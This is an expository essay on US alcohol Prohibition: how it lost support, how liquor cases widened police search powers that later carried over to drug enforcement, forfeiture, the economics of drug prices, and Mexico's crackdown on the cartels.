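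The evidence on immigrants is mixed. In a Carnegie Council interview, McGirr explains that gangs often produced liquor in poor immigrant neighbourhoods, partly because the police there were willing to ignore it. Residents suffered the gangs' violence and the police crackdowns that followed. She also cites a study by the social scientist Edith Abbott, which found that foreign-born people were less likely to be arrested than people born in the United States, including for Prohibition offences. The Indiana branch of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union had claimed that foreigners committed 75 percent of liquor violations.

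Both findings could be true. Police might have raided immigrant districts heavily and still arrested fewer foreign-born people overall, if most arrests were elsewhere. The American-born children of immigrants also counted as natives in such statistics. Abbott's finding weakens any claim that officers arrested foreigners wherever they could, but it doesn't contradict the evidence of unequal treatment by class and race.

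Arrest figures also leave out private violence. The second Ku Klux Klan, founded in 1915, grew rapidly after 1920, and Garb puts its membership at two to five million by the mid-1920s. McGirr attributes much of this growth to Prohibition. Recruiters told white Protestants that the Klan would clean up bootlegging where the police had failed, and they directed the campaign against Catholics and immigrants. In Williamson County, Illinois, Klansmen carried out violent liquor raids that drove many immigrants out. Elsewhere they sometimes worked with the police and sometimes fought them. In Colorado Springs, McGirr says, the Klan used raids on other sellers to build its own bootlegging ring.

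Prohibition gave people who already shared the Klan's hatreds a legal reason to enter their neighbours' homes, at a time when the government lacked the staff to enforce the ban.

### How Prohibition lost its support

According to the Wickersham Commission, Prohibition had depended on an alliance between people who believed that nobody should drink and people who accepted moderate drinking but mainly wanted to abolish the saloon. The alliance lasted only as long as the choice was between Prohibition and the saloon. Once the saloons had closed, the second group saw no reason to punish people for a glass of wine at dinner. The commission considered the closing of the saloons a real gain and noted that few people wanted them back.

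Enforcement turned many lukewarm supporters of Prohibition into opponents. Agents searched homes unlawfully, relied on informers and shot people, and some advocates of the law publicly approved of the killings. The government also taxed bootleggers' profits as income. This was an effective way to catch large operators who had not declared their profits, but many citizens resented it because they thought it amounted to licensing the trade.

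Some legal businesses also profited from the law's failure. US production of corn sugar, which illegal distillers favoured, rose from 157 million pounds in 1919 to 896 million in 1929, and Lemann knew of no legitimate use that explained the increase. In *Enforcement*, the commission observed that influential and otherwise law-abiding people now had a financial interest in weak enforcement.

States began to withdraw from enforcing Prohibition before the Depression. New York repealed its own prohibition law in 1923, Montana in 1926 and Wisconsin in 1929, and Massachusetts voters did the same in 1930. Federal law still applied in these states, but state officers no longer had a state law to enforce, and the Bureau had too few agents to replace them. Even states that kept their laws increasingly left enforcement to the federal government.

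Support for repealing Prohibition nearly doubled between two large polls by the Literary Digest, a weekly magazine. Rusty Cans' *The Wickersham Commission*, a page on a beer-can collectors' site, puts it at 20.6 percent in 1922 and 40.4 percent in 1930. In the same figures, support for Prohibition as it stood fell from 38.5 to 30.5 percent, and support for allowing only light wine and beer fell from 40.1 to 29.1 percent. The 1930 poll drew nearly five million replies, but respondents chose whether to reply and may not have represented the public.

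If the polls are roughly right, about 61 percent of respondents already wanted the law weakened or repealed in 1922, and the share had grown only to about 70 percent by 1930. The larger change was that people who disliked the law shifted from wanting legal beer to wanting repeal. Experience of enforcement is a plausible reason, though the pollsters did not ask why people held their views.

Prohibition also changed how people voted. McGirr argues in the Carnegie Council interview that anger at the law and at the Klan drew immigrant voters into the Democratic Party in 1928, when it nominated Al Smith, a Catholic opponent of Prohibition. Smith lost to Hoover, but many of these voters stayed with the party and helped elect Franklin Roosevelt in 1932.

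By then the Depression had left nearly a quarter of American workers without jobs, and supporters of repeal could promise work in breweries and bars, as well as tax revenue. The Wickersham Commission noted that the federal government had for many years drawn over a quarter of its income from liquor. The income tax had since replaced much of that revenue, but it brought in less as incomes collapsed, so a liquor tax appealed to the government and to people who paid income tax.

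The Depression explains the timing of repeal better than it explains the loss of support. State withdrawals and the doubling of support for repeal in the Digest polls came before the worst of the slump, and opponents could make the revenue argument throughout the 1920s but did not win with it. Yet as late as January 1931, only two of the eleven commissioners wanted outright repeal, and Hoover opposed it. Congress and three quarters of the states probably would not have ended Prohibition within the next three years without the economic crisis and the change of government it brought.

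Repeal was still popular for its own sake. At the Democratic convention in June 1932, Garb recounts, some delegates tried to turn attention to the unemployed with the slogan "Bread not Booze", but the hall cheered the repeal proposal for half an hour. Congress sent the Twenty-first Amendment to the states in February 1933 for ratification by specially elected conventions, a method that *Statement by George W. Wickersham* had suggested as a fair test of public opinion.

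### What better administration could have fixed

Wickersham thought the country had not yet given Prohibition a fair trial. He counted seven years of very imperfect enforcement and only three of trying to repair the damage, and he refused to abandon such a large experiment on that record. Some of the failures he had in mind were avoidable. Congress had exempted agents from civil service examinations, and the service had not trained them. After both policies changed in 1927, turnover and dismissals fell within three years.

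Better staffing could not remove the money behind the bribes. The Wickersham Commission traced corruption to the profits of the liquor trade and doubted that profits would fall much while so many people were willing to pay for liquor. The government could not raise salaries enough to match what sellers could offer. Better-paid and better-chosen officers would take fewer bribes, but sellers would keep offering them, and most of the local police they approached did not work for the federal government.

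Whether more staff would help depended on how many places they had to watch. Lemann believed the government could control industrial alcohol at reasonable cost, because only 49 plants, owned by 21 corporations, held permits to produce it. Supervising the 207 breweries with permits would take an estimated four men each, or about 830 in all. Small stills and home production were harder to control. In the year to June 1930, officers seized more than 24,000 distilleries and stills, yet liquor remained easy to buy in every sizeable city. The Bureau then had 1,786 agents and investigators for the entire country. The commission's staff study proposed about 3,000, but Lemann thought the job would need many thousands, with courts and prisons to match, and that the American system of government could not accommodate such a force.

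Success against one source could also move the trade elsewhere. When federal agencies began to coordinate their work at Detroit, declared liquor shipments from the Canadian side opposite the city fell, but shipments from other points along the river rose by more than that amount. In *Enforcement*, the commission attributes the decline in diverted industrial alcohol after 1926 both to better permit controls and to illegal distillers having learned to make liquor so cheaply that bootleggers needed less industrial alcohol.

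Virginia and Kansas both supported Prohibition and worked hard to enforce it, so their results give a rough idea of how hard the task was even without poor administration. Virginia's own enforcement department cooperated fully with an able federal administrator, but arrests for drunkenness in Richmond still rose by more than a third in five years. Zealous police could have caused some of that rise, but witnesses also reported more liquor in circulation, and prices suggested the same. In Kansas, which had been dry for over fifty years, a federal survey rated enforcement "fairly normal" in 101 of the 105 counties, but bad or at best fair in the main cities and bad in the mining areas.

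Results in the rural counties suggest that Prohibition was enforceable where most people already agreed with it. In the cities, the same state laws and a similar effort achieved much less. Agents could seldom enter homes without a warrant, and the commission accepted that the government had virtually given up on stopping home production. It recommended education instead, but thought this might already be too late where opinion had turned against Prohibition.

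Unequal enforcement also had causes that better management could reduce but not remove. The government could have hired agents who did not raid homes unlawfully and prosecuted the Klan for doing so. But it could not have detected drinking in private clubs as easily as in street-corner bars without searching many clubs and homes, and the commission opposed giving federal agents wider search powers. Baker (1931), in *Statement by Newton D. Baker*, agreed that the recommended reforms would make enforcement more effective, but still thought the problem "insoluble" as long as the law required the federal government to police settled habits that so many people saw nothing wrong with.

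## How liquor and drug cases widened the power to search

By the time the Wickersham Commission opposed wider search powers in 1931, the Supreme Court had already let agents in several liquor cases hide on private land, search cars and tap telephones without a warrant. Police later used most of these powers in drug cases, and gained others.

### The Fourth Amendment in 1920

The Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. It allows judges to issue a warrant only on probable cause, a reasonable belief, based on known facts, that a search will find illegal goods or evidence of a crime. The wording leaves open what counts as a search, when police can search without a warrant, and what should happen if they search unlawfully.

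According to Del Bianco's *How Prohibition Rewrote the Fourth Amendment* (2026), the amendment rarely came before the Supreme Court for most of its history, and the Court first interpreted it at length in 1878 and 1886. In the 1886 case, *Boyd v. United States*, the Court refused to let the government demand an importer's invoices for 35 cases of plate glass, and told judges to interpret the amendment generously, in the citizen's favour. In *Weeks v. United States* (1914), officers had searched a man's home without a warrant, and prosecutors had used his papers to convict him of sending lottery tickets by post. The Court ruled that federal prosecutors could not use papers seized in this way. This is the exclusionary rule, which keeps evidence from an unlawful search out of a trial. The Court did not require state courts to follow it until 1961.

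The rule gave liquor defendants a strong reason to challenge searches, because the main evidence against them was often the liquor itself, and a defendant who got it excluded had a good chance of going free. Federal courts handled 34,230 criminal cases in 1920. In 1929 they handled 56,455 Prohibition cases alone, 66.2 percent of their criminal caseload. One Minnesota judge sentenced 112 defendants in 193 minutes. Judges repeatedly had to decide whether the amendment covered a barn, a suitcase or the back room of a saloon, and they disagreed. *Recent Developments in the Law of Search and Seizure* (Fraenkel, 1928) already described the subject's "rapid development" under Prohibition.

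### Open land, cars and telephone wires

*Hester v. United States* (1924) concerned the land around a house. Officers in South Carolina, acting on a tip and without a warrant, crossed a fence onto land belonging to Charlie Hester's father and hid 50 to 100 yards from the family home. They saw Hester hand another man a quart bottle. The two men ran when the officers showed themselves, and dropped their containers of whisky after an officer fired his pistol.

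Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld the conviction for a unanimous Court in a single paragraph. He held that the amendment did not cover "open fields", so it made no difference whether the officers had trespassed. The men had also abandoned the whisky, so the officers had not seized it in the legal sense. Holmes traced the distinction between house and field to the common law, citing the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone. Del Bianco finds no support for the distinction in that passage of Blackstone.

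*Carroll v. United States* (1925) did more to change everyday policing. In September 1921 undercover agents tried to buy liquor from George Carroll. He never delivered it, but they noted his car. In December agents stopped the car on the road from Detroit to Grand Rapids, tore open the upholstery and found 68 bottles. They had no warrant and no specific information that Carroll was carrying liquor that day.

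Chief Justice William Howard Taft held that officers could search a car without a warrant if they had probable cause to believe it contained contraband. A car could leave the area before an officer could find a judge, and federal law had long allowed similar searches of ships and wagons. Taft also noted that Congress had required warrants to search dwellings under Prohibition, but not to search cars. But he wrote that it would be "intolerable and unreasonable" to stop every car on the chance of finding liquor.

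*Carroll* let officers decide at the roadside whether they had enough evidence to search a car, a decision that a judge makes before the search when police seek a warrant. A judge usually reviews the officer's decision only if the officer finds something and prosecutors bring a case. A driver whose car turns out to contain nothing illegal could sue, but has little to gain from it.

Justices James McReynolds and George Sutherland dissented. McReynolds, writing for both, argued that federal law did not authorise the arrests, and asked what would remain of the Fourth Amendment if an officer could stop a traveller on mere suspicion of a minor offence. *American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, notes that the two were the Court's most conservative members.

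*Olmstead v. United States* (1928) extended police power from searches on the road to telephone wiretaps. Roy Olmstead, a former police lieutenant, ran a business smuggling Canadian whisky into Seattle. *Eavesdropping on History* (Krouse, 2011) reports that he had more than 75 employees, made over $200,000 a month at his peak and did not let his crew carry weapons. Federal agents tapped eight telephones for nearly five months and typed 775 pages of notes. They connected the taps in the street and in the basement of an office building, and never entered the defendants' homes or offices. Wiretapping was a crime in Washington State. Mabel Walker Willebrandt, the assistant attorney general in charge of Prohibition cases, thought it so dangerous that she withdrew from the case.

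The Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four. In the excerpts in the National Constitution Center's *Olmstead v. United States (1928)*, Taft reasoned that the amendment covers material things. The agents had only listened, so they had not searched a place or seized an object. He argued that the wires outside Olmstead's house were no more part of it than the highways beneath them. He added that Congress could pass a law to protect telephone calls.

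Justice Louis Brandeis answered that the amendment's framers had named houses and papers because breaking in was then the only way a government could get at private life. He argued that the principle had to cover new methods that achieved the same result. He thought a wiretap was worse than opening a letter, because it exposed everyone who spoke to the suspect by phone, whatever they talked about. He also expected the methods to improve, so that the government might one day show a jury private papers without taking them from the drawer. He wrote that the Constitution gave people "the right to be let alone" and that any unjustified intrusion on their privacy violated it, whatever the means.

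### Why the home kept its protection

The Court was much stricter about private homes. Del Bianco lists six of its liquor cases that involved a dwelling protected by the Volstead Act or the Fourth Amendment, and the defendant won each one. The Court treated drug cases the same way. In *Agnello v. United States* (1925), officers arrested a narcotics suspect and then searched his home, several blocks away, without a warrant. The Court held the search unlawful and cited the Prohibition statutes to show how contrary such searches were to American law.

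Part of the explanation is that the Fourth Amendment names houses, but it also names persons, papers and effects, and the Court had not ranked them before 1920. Del Bianco gives more weight to Congress. The Volstead Act barred judges from issuing a warrant to search a private dwelling for liquor unless someone was selling it there. In 1921 Congress also made it a crime for a federal agent to search a dwelling without a warrant. People could legally drink at home, so Congress had less reason to send agents there.

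This meant that officers could almost never lawfully search the home of a family making liquor for its own use. Some lower courts found that absurd and ignored the statute. In *Wida v. United States* (1931), officers drove 120 miles to a house without a warrant, smelled fermentation, arrested the owner at the door and found a still inside. They had information that he made liquor but none that he sold it. The appeals court upheld the search, reasoning that officers would otherwise be powerless to stop a man from openly running a distillery in his house. The Supreme Court disagreed the next year in *Grau v. United States*, holding that Congress had intended to preserve the protection of the home.

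### Two explanations for the rulings

Scholars disagree about why the justices ruled as they did. Murchison (1982), in *Prohibition and the Fourth Amendment*, attributes the decisions to "major shifts in public opinion" about Prohibition. On this view, the Court helped the agents while the ban was popular and restrained them as support fell. Murchison (1994), in *Federal Criminal Law Doctrines*, also covers entrapment, double jeopardy and jury trial, and treats the period as a case study of how law responds to social change.

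Del Bianco thinks the Eighteenth Amendment itself mattered more. It made the ban on liquor part of the Constitution, so judges could treat the need to enforce the ban as a reason to find a search "reasonable". Some lower courts said they were doing this. In *United States v. Bateman* (1922), a California judge wrote that without the Eighteenth Amendment he might have had an entirely different idea of what was unreasonable. In *Milam v. United States* (1924), agents waiting at a Virginia bridge for a load of liquor stopped a truck and found 18 undocumented Chinese immigrants but no liquor. The appeals court upheld the search in the light of the Eighteenth Amendment, although the charges were for immigration offences.

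Taft's letters support Del Bianco's account of *Carroll*. Taft wrote to his son that he was having to establish "some rather new principle". The next day, while writing the opinion, he told a colleague that he would try not to suggest that the Court was making new law, and would present the ruling as old principles applied to the conditions the Eighteenth Amendment had created.

The 20 Supreme Court cases that Del Bianco tabulates give some support to both explanations. The government won 9 of the 13 cases decided from 1921 to 1928, but only 1 of the 7 decided from 1931 to 1933, when support for Prohibition was collapsing. Murchison's explanation predicts this change. The place searched also mattered, since the government lost all six cases about protected dwellings but won 10 of the other 14.

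Del Bianco replies that the government's late defeats outside the home were easy cases. In one, agents had shown a suspect a paper and falsely called it a warrant. In another, agents had received complaints about a garage for a year and never applied for a warrant. The Court overruled none of its earlier decisions, and in *Husty v. United States* (1931) it reaffirmed *Carroll*. There were also few cases, and the Court chose most of the cases it heard after 1925, so a change in results could reflect a change in which cases it took.

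His own explanation has weak points too. He does not count the lower-court rulings on each side, and he cites more than a dozen that refused to weaken the Fourth Amendment for the sake of the Eighteenth. He also plays down a simpler reason for *Carroll*, which is that a car can leave quickly. Taft's opinion, as Gillman and colleagues reprint it, plainly relies on this reason and refers to contraband in general as well as liquor. That made the rule easy to apply to drugs, which no constitutional amendment has banned. Neither the Eighteenth Amendment nor public support for Prohibition can explain why courts kept these search powers after 1933, when both were gone.

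### From liquor to drugs

The later Supreme Court decisions that Del Bianco lists as relying on the liquor cases all involved drugs. In *United States v. Ross* (1982) and *California v. Acevedo* (1991), the Court applied *Carroll* to bags and packages inside cars. In *Oliver v. United States* (1984), it applied *Hester* to a marijuana field in Kentucky that police reached by walking past a locked gate and "No Trespassing" signs.

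*Olmstead* was the main exception. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth to record a man placing bets. The Court held that they needed a warrant because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Justice John Harlan proposed a two-part test that later courts adopted, under which the amendment applies if the person expected privacy and society accepts that expectation as reasonable. Black dissented, arguing, as Taft had held in *Olmstead*, that the amendment's words could not stretch to overheard conversations. *A Liberal House Divided* (2005) criticises the test for freeing judges from rules that had limited their discretion.

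The test also helped the police. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), one state trooper stopped a man for speeding, and another led a drug dog around the car while the first wrote the ticket. The dog reacted, and the troopers found marijuana in the trunk. The Court held that the sniff was not a search, because it could reveal only contraband and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in contraband. Some judges had argued similarly in the 1920s that a bootlegger could not complain about the seizure of liquor he had no right to own.

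Police also needed a reason to stop the car. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plainclothes officers in a part of Washington, D.C., known for drug dealing saw a truck wait a long time at a stop sign, turn without signalling and drive off fast. They stopped it and saw bags of crack cocaine in the passenger's hands. The defendants argued that the officers had made a pretext stop, using a traffic violation as an excuse to look for drugs. The Court unanimously held that the officers' motive did not matter as long as they had probable cause to believe the driver had broken a traffic law.

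Under these rulings, an officer who wants to investigate a car can usually find a lawful reason to stop it, because almost every driver breaks some traffic rule on a long journey. A dog can then sniff the car while the officer writes the ticket. If the dog reacts, the officer will usually have probable cause, and *Carroll* allows a full search without a warrant. Taft's limit on random stops remains in force, but it protects drivers much less than it did when police needed evidence of smuggling to stop them.

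Police still needed a warrant to search a home, but drug enforcement changed how they carried it out. Officers normally have to knock, announce themselves and give the occupants a chance to open the door. Drug suspects could use that time to flush the evidence. In the Comprehensive Drug Abuse Prevention and Control Act of 1970, Congress therefore allowed judges to issue no-knock warrants in federal drug cases, which let officers break in unannounced. Congress repealed the provision in 1974, but police continued to enter homes without knocking under state law and court rulings.

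### Forfeiture and police budgets

Civil forfeiture lets the government take property by suing the property, without convicting the owner of a crime. Prohibition agents seized cars too, but under the Volstead Act the courts normally sold a car only after convicting the driver, and the remaining money went to the Treasury. The Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1984 let the police keep much of the money from forfeitures. If a local department seizes $10,000 in suspected drug money and passes the case to the federal government, the department can receive up to $8,000.

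Several economists have studied whether letting police keep seized assets changed what police did. *Entrepreneurial Police and Drug Enforcement Policy* (Mast, Benson and Rasmussen, 2000) compared places where state law allowed this with places where it did not. It estimated that these laws raised drug arrests by about 18 percent and the share of all arrests that were for drugs by about 20 percent. But states already keen on drug enforcement may have been more likely to pass such laws, which would make the estimates too high.

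Baicker and Jacobson (2007), in *Finders Keepers*, found that local governments took back part of the gain by cutting police budgets when seizures rose, and that police responded to what they could keep after these cuts. This is better evidence that money mattered, because it links police behaviour to the money they kept and not just to the wording of the law. Holcomb, Kovandzic and Williams (2011), in *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Equitable Sharing, and Policing for Profit in the United States*, found that departments in states with stricter forfeiture laws received more money through the federal scheme, which let them avoid their own state's limits. Together these studies make it likely that forfeiture moved police effort towards drugs, though the size of the shift is uncertain.

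### Traffic searches after cannabis became legal

Voters in Colorado and Washington legalised recreational cannabis for adults in late 2012, which let researchers measure how many searches had depended on the ban. For *A Large-Scale Analysis of Racial Disparities in Police Stops Across the United States*, Pierson, Simoiu, Overgoor and colleagues (2020) collected records of about 95 million traffic stops by 21 state patrol agencies and 35 city police departments. They compared how often state patrol officers searched stopped drivers before and after legalisation in the two states, then looked at 12 states where recreational cannabis was still illegal. They excluded officers' routine searches after an arrest, since these do not depend on suspicion of drugs.

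Searches of drivers fell sharply in Colorado and Washington soon after legalisation, and the other states had no similar drop. Press reports on an earlier version of the analysis, published in 2017, put the fall at nearly half. Searches fell for white, Black and Hispanic drivers, though officers still appeared to search Black and Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence than they required for white drivers.

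Searches probably fell because the smell or sight of cannabis had often given officers probable cause, and after 2012 it usually no longer did. If so, a ban on one drug had accounted for nearly half of these searches. The comparison with other states makes a national change in policing an unlikely cause, but it cannot rule out a change in patrol policy within the two states. The result covers only state patrols, which mostly work on highways, so the effect on city streets could differ. Heroin and cocaine remained illegal, as did cannabis for people under 21, so the study does not show how many searches all drug laws together produced.

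Between 2011 and 2013, no court narrowed *Carroll* or *Whren*. Officers in both states kept the same constitutional powers but had fewer occasions to use them.

### Which powers lasted

*Carroll* and *Hester* still apply more than ninety years after Prohibition ended. The Supreme Court has refused to extend *Carroll* to a vehicle parked beside a house, and some state courts and legislatures give open land more protection than *Hester* does. Neither change affects an ordinary search on a public road. *Whren* also remains the national rule, but a 2020 Virginia law barred police from stopping drivers solely for certain minor faults, such as a broken brake light when the others work, and from searching a car because it smells of marijuana.

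Congress began to undo *Olmstead* long before *Katz*. The Communications Act of 1934 banned intercepting telephone calls and disclosing what was heard, and in 1937 the Supreme Court ruled that it barred wiretap evidence from federal trials. In 1968, a year after *Katz*, Congress allowed wiretaps again, but normally only with a judge's approval, which was not required in Olmstead's case. Police used these wiretaps mainly in drug cases.

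The courts have limited police use of drug dogs most strictly at the home. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Supreme Court held that bringing a dog to a front porch to sniff for drugs is a search. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), it held that police may not prolong a completed traffic stop to wait for a dog without reasonable suspicion of a crime. Officers can still use a dog that arrives before they finish with the ticket.

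Limits on no-knock raids have been less consistent. In *Richards v. Wisconsin* (1997), the Court refused to exempt all serious drug cases from the duty to knock, but it allowed officers to enter unannounced if they reasonably suspected that knocking would be dangerous or let someone destroy evidence. That suspicion is often plausible in a drug case. In *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006), the Court ruled that prosecutors could use evidence found after police wrongly entered without waiting at the door, so officers lost little by ignoring the rule. After police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Breonna Taylor during a drug raid on her home in 2020, the city and several states banned or restricted no-knock warrants.

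Forfeiture has changed mostly through legislation. In 2000 Congress required the federal government to prove that property was more likely than not connected to a crime. Previously, the owner had to prove that it was not. New Mexico abolished civil forfeiture in 2015. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had sold a small amount of heroin and lost a $42,000 Land Rover, worth more than four times the maximum fine for his offence. The Court held that the constitutional ban on excessive fines applies to the states, but it left civil forfeiture in place.

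## What enforcement did to the cocaine, heroin and fentanyl trades

With wider search powers and money from forfeitures, American police arrested far more drug sellers, and courts sent far more of them to prison. Kuziemko and Levitt (2004) report in *An empirical analysis of imprisoning drug offenders* that US prisons held about 24,000 people for drug crimes in 1980 and nearly 400,000 in 2000. The main purpose of enforcement was to reduce drug use by making drugs scarcer and more expensive, but cocaine and heroin became much cheaper over the same period.

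### How risk raises the price

In *Risks and Prices*, Reuter and Kleiman (1986) argued that drug dealers pass the costs of enforcement on to their customers. These costs, together called the risk premium, include replacing seized shipments and the extra money dealers want for risking prison or violence. Miners and deep-sea divers likewise earn more than people who do similar work in safety.

The risk premium can make up most of a drug's retail price. In *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, Caulkins and Reuter (2010) attribute 24 percent of the 1990 retail price of cocaine to compensation for the risk of prison and 33 percent to compensation for the risk of violence. The wholesale price in Colombia accounted for only 1 percent. Importing the drug accounted for 12 percent, nearly all of it payment for risk. A courier company would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami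 for less than $50, but a kilogram of cocaine gained about $13,500 in value on the way.

These shares are rough. The figure for violence comes from Washington, D.C., in the late 1980s, when the city's drug market was near its peak and unusually violent. Prohibition cannot explain the whole gap between farm and street prices, since coffee also costs far more in a shop than on a farm. Drug sellers, like bootleggers, also avoid taxes and regulation.

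Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) turned the theory into a formula in *The Market for Illegal Goods*. In a competitive market, the price of a unit of the drug settles at the seller's expected cost:

price = (c + A) × (1 + θ) + θ × F

Here c is what it would cost to supply the drug legally, A is what the seller spends on avoiding detection, and F is the money value of the punishment for each unit caught. The odds of capture, θ, are the number of units the police catch for each one that gets through. Suppose c and A are both 20, F is 200, and the police catch one unit in five, or one for every four that get through, so θ is 0.25. Producing and hiding a unit costs 40, replacing losses raises this to 50, and the expected punishment adds another 50. The price is therefore 100, of which 20 is production cost and 80 is risk premium.

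Now suppose that tougher enforcement doubles the premium to 160, which raises the price to 180. The effect on drug use depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is −0.5 at every price, use falls to 1.8^−0.5 of its old level, a drop of about 25 percent, but total spending on the drug rises by about 34 percent because each unit costs 80 percent more. If the elasticity is −1.5, use falls by about 59 percent and spending by about 25 percent.

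Spending on drugs funds the trade's couriers, guns and bribes, and some users steal to pay for drugs. When demand is inelastic (a price elasticity between 0 and −1), tougher enforcement reduces drug use but raises spending, which draws more resources into the trade. Becker and colleagues report that most estimates for illegal drugs are around −0.5, but Kuziemko and Levitt cite estimates from −0.2 to −1.8, so it is uncertain whether spending rises or falls. Addicts may also cut back more over several years than they do at first.

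The formula also implies that enforcement is worthwhile only if drug use does a lot of harm to other people. With an elasticity of −0.5, preventing one more unit of use, worth 100 to its user, increases total spending on the trade by about 100. Society loses both the 100 that the user would have gained and the extra 100 that the trade consumes. Even if policing costs nothing, preventing that unit therefore produces a net benefit only if the unit would have done more than 200 of harm to others.

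Becker and colleagues conclude that a tax on legal drugs could reduce use more cheaply, because the money would go to the government instead of to smuggling. They assume the government could punish untaxed sellers heavily enough to drive them out, and that legalisation would not increase demand for drugs. They admit that the evidence on the second assumption is unclear.

The risk premium is also only an average. Caulkins and Reuter imagine dealers who each face a 50 percent chance of prison and would want $500,000 to serve the sentence, so each charges an extra $250,000. Half of them stay free and keep the money, while the rest go to prison for $250,000 less than they wanted. Longer sentences raise the price every dealer charges, which makes the dealers who are never caught richer.

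### Why prices fell as imprisonment rose

Researchers usually adjust drug prices for purity as well as inflation. If a gram of powder costs $100 and is half cocaine, the price is $200 per pure gram. By this measure, cocaine in 2005 cost 25 percent as much as in 1985, although Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a seller's risk of prison rose more than fivefold. Most of the fall in price came in the 1980s. Prices changed little in the 1990s, then fell about another 25 percent between 2000 and 2007. Heroin prices also fell substantially.

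Part of the early fall may have occurred because the market grew faster than enforcement. If sales increase tenfold and enforcement only fivefold, the risk on each kilogram falls by half. Cocaine sales may have grown faster than imprisonment in the early 1980s. But market growth cannot explain the later years, because the estimated numbers of chronic cocaine and heroin users both fell by about a third between 1988 and 2000 while the number of prisoners kept rising.

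Other costs of the trade probably fell. Kuziemko and Levitt suggest that producers, smugglers and retailers became more efficient. Caulkins and Reuter add that the market may have become less violent as the people in it aged, so sellers would have wanted less pay for facing physical danger. The share of people entering cocaine treatment who were over 40 rose from 15 percent in 1992 to 47 percent in 2006. Prison may have helped dealers replace arrested workers, since people with a criminal record have trouble finding legal jobs. Some sellers may also have misjudged their risk of prison, or taken years to notice that it had risen.

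Under any of these explanations, prices might still have fallen further without the arrests. To test this, Kuziemko and Levitt estimated cocaine prices in each state and year from federal agents' undercover purchases, then compared them with drug arrests per person and the share of those arrests that led to prison. They allowed for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. They estimated that the increase in punishment between 1985 and 1996 made cocaine 5 to 15 percent more expensive than it would otherwise have been, a small effect compared with a price fall of three quarters.

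Most of the estimated effect on prices came from arrests. An extra 280 drug arrests per 100,000 residents were associated with prices 12 to 22 percent higher, but the link between imprisonment and prices was weak and could have been zero. The method has trouble separating cause from effect. A surge in demand could raise both prices and arrests, which would exaggerate the effect of policing. If police responded to falling prices by making more arrests, policing would look less effective than it was. Kuziemko and Levitt thought the rise in imprisonment was unlikely to have been worth its cost, although they estimated that it reduced violent and property crime by 1 to 3 percent.

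A later review of the few available studies, Pollack and Reuter's *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (2014), found little evidence that increasing the risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises drug prices. It also found that prohibition itself keeps prices far above what a legal market would charge. Caulkins and Reuter similarly think that, in established markets, illegality and modest enforcement, roughly the American level of 1980, produce most of the effect on price, and that further enforcement adds little.

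Seizing drugs at the border may be especially ineffective, depending on how sellers pass on the added cost. Caulkins and Reuter give the example of a kilogram of heroin that costs $50,000 on arrival in the country and sells for $500,000 on the street. If tighter border controls raise the import price to $75,000 and each later seller passes on only the extra $25,000, the street price rises by 5 percent. If sellers' costs instead rise in proportion to the drug's value, because a more valuable packet is more tempting to steal, the street price rises by 50 percent. It is not clear from price records which is closer to the truth.

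### Mexico's crackdown on traffickers

In December 2006, President Felipe Calderón of the National Action Party (PAN) sent 6,500 federal troops against Mexico's drug traffickers, and by the end of his term in 2012 about 45,000 troops were involved. Drug-related killings rose sharply. This does not prove that the crackdown caused the increase, because a government may send troops where it expects violence.

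Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, got around this problem by comparing towns where PAN, President Calderón's party, narrowly won the election for mayor with towns where it narrowly lost. Mayors choose the local police chief, and PAN mayors were more likely to ask federal forces for help. Luck plays a large part when the margin is a few votes, whereas towns that PAN won by a landslide may differ from those it lost badly. Her main sample had 152 municipalities where PAN won or lost by no more than five percentage points in 2007 or 2008. The two groups were similar in 25 characteristics, including income, population and earlier politics.

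Municipalities where the PAN narrowly won the mayor's office had 27 to 33 more drug-related killings per 100,000 residents a year than those where it narrowly lost. In a town of 50,000 people, that is about 15 more deaths a year. The effect lasted throughout the mayor's term. Traffickers killing each other accounted for more than 85 percent of Mexico's drug-related violence, and the increase was largest in the places most valuable for smuggling. Dell concludes that arrests weakened the group that controlled a town and that rivals then fought to take it over. Traffickers had little to fear from the courts, because police made an arrest in under 20 percent of Mexican homicides and in 3 to 7 percent in several of the most violent states.

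She also tested whether drug traffic moved elsewhere. She built a computer model of Mexico's road network in which traffickers took the cheapest route from drug-producing areas to the US border while avoiding municipalities that PAN had narrowly won. When an election result shifted a predicted route into another municipality, the value of drugs seized there rose by 18 percent, and the monthly chance of a drug-related killing there rose from 4.8 to 6.2 percent.

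Seizures are a good check on Dell's predicted routes because she did not use them to make the predictions. But they cannot show how much of the original traffic moved and how much stopped. The amount of Mexican heroin in the US market increased during the crackdown, and Dell thinks a large, lasting fall in drug use is unlikely. Her results come from towns with close elections and measure what happened when the mayor's party changed, so they could miss benefits that took longer to appear. In Baja California, which federal officials presented as a success, violence rose after a large federal operation and later declined.

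### Bribes and Genaro García Luna

Genaro García Luna, Calderón's security minister, was one of the main organisers of the crackdown on the cartels. In February 2023 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted him of taking bribes from the Sinaloa cartel, and in October 2024 a judge sentenced him to more than 38 years in prison. Prosecutors said he had taken millions of dollars over many years, let cocaine shipments pass and given the cartel information about investigations and rivals. Much of the case depended on former traffickers who hoped their testimony would shorten their sentences. García Luna denied the charges.

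The risk premium made such bribes affordable. A $1 million bribe to an official to protect a five-tonne shipment of cocaine would come to $200 a kilogram, or about 1.5 percent of the $13,500 that Caulkins and Reuter say a kilogram gained in price between Colombia and Miami. An official who can also send troops against a competitor is worth even more. Traffickers corrupted lower ranks as well, and Dell describes municipal police who told them who was passing through town.

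One conviction cannot show how common bribery was, or whether the crackdown increased it. Drug-related corruption was already widespread under earlier Mexican governments, which mostly left traffickers alone. Dell found no sign that differences in corruption between the parties explained the killings after PAN victories.

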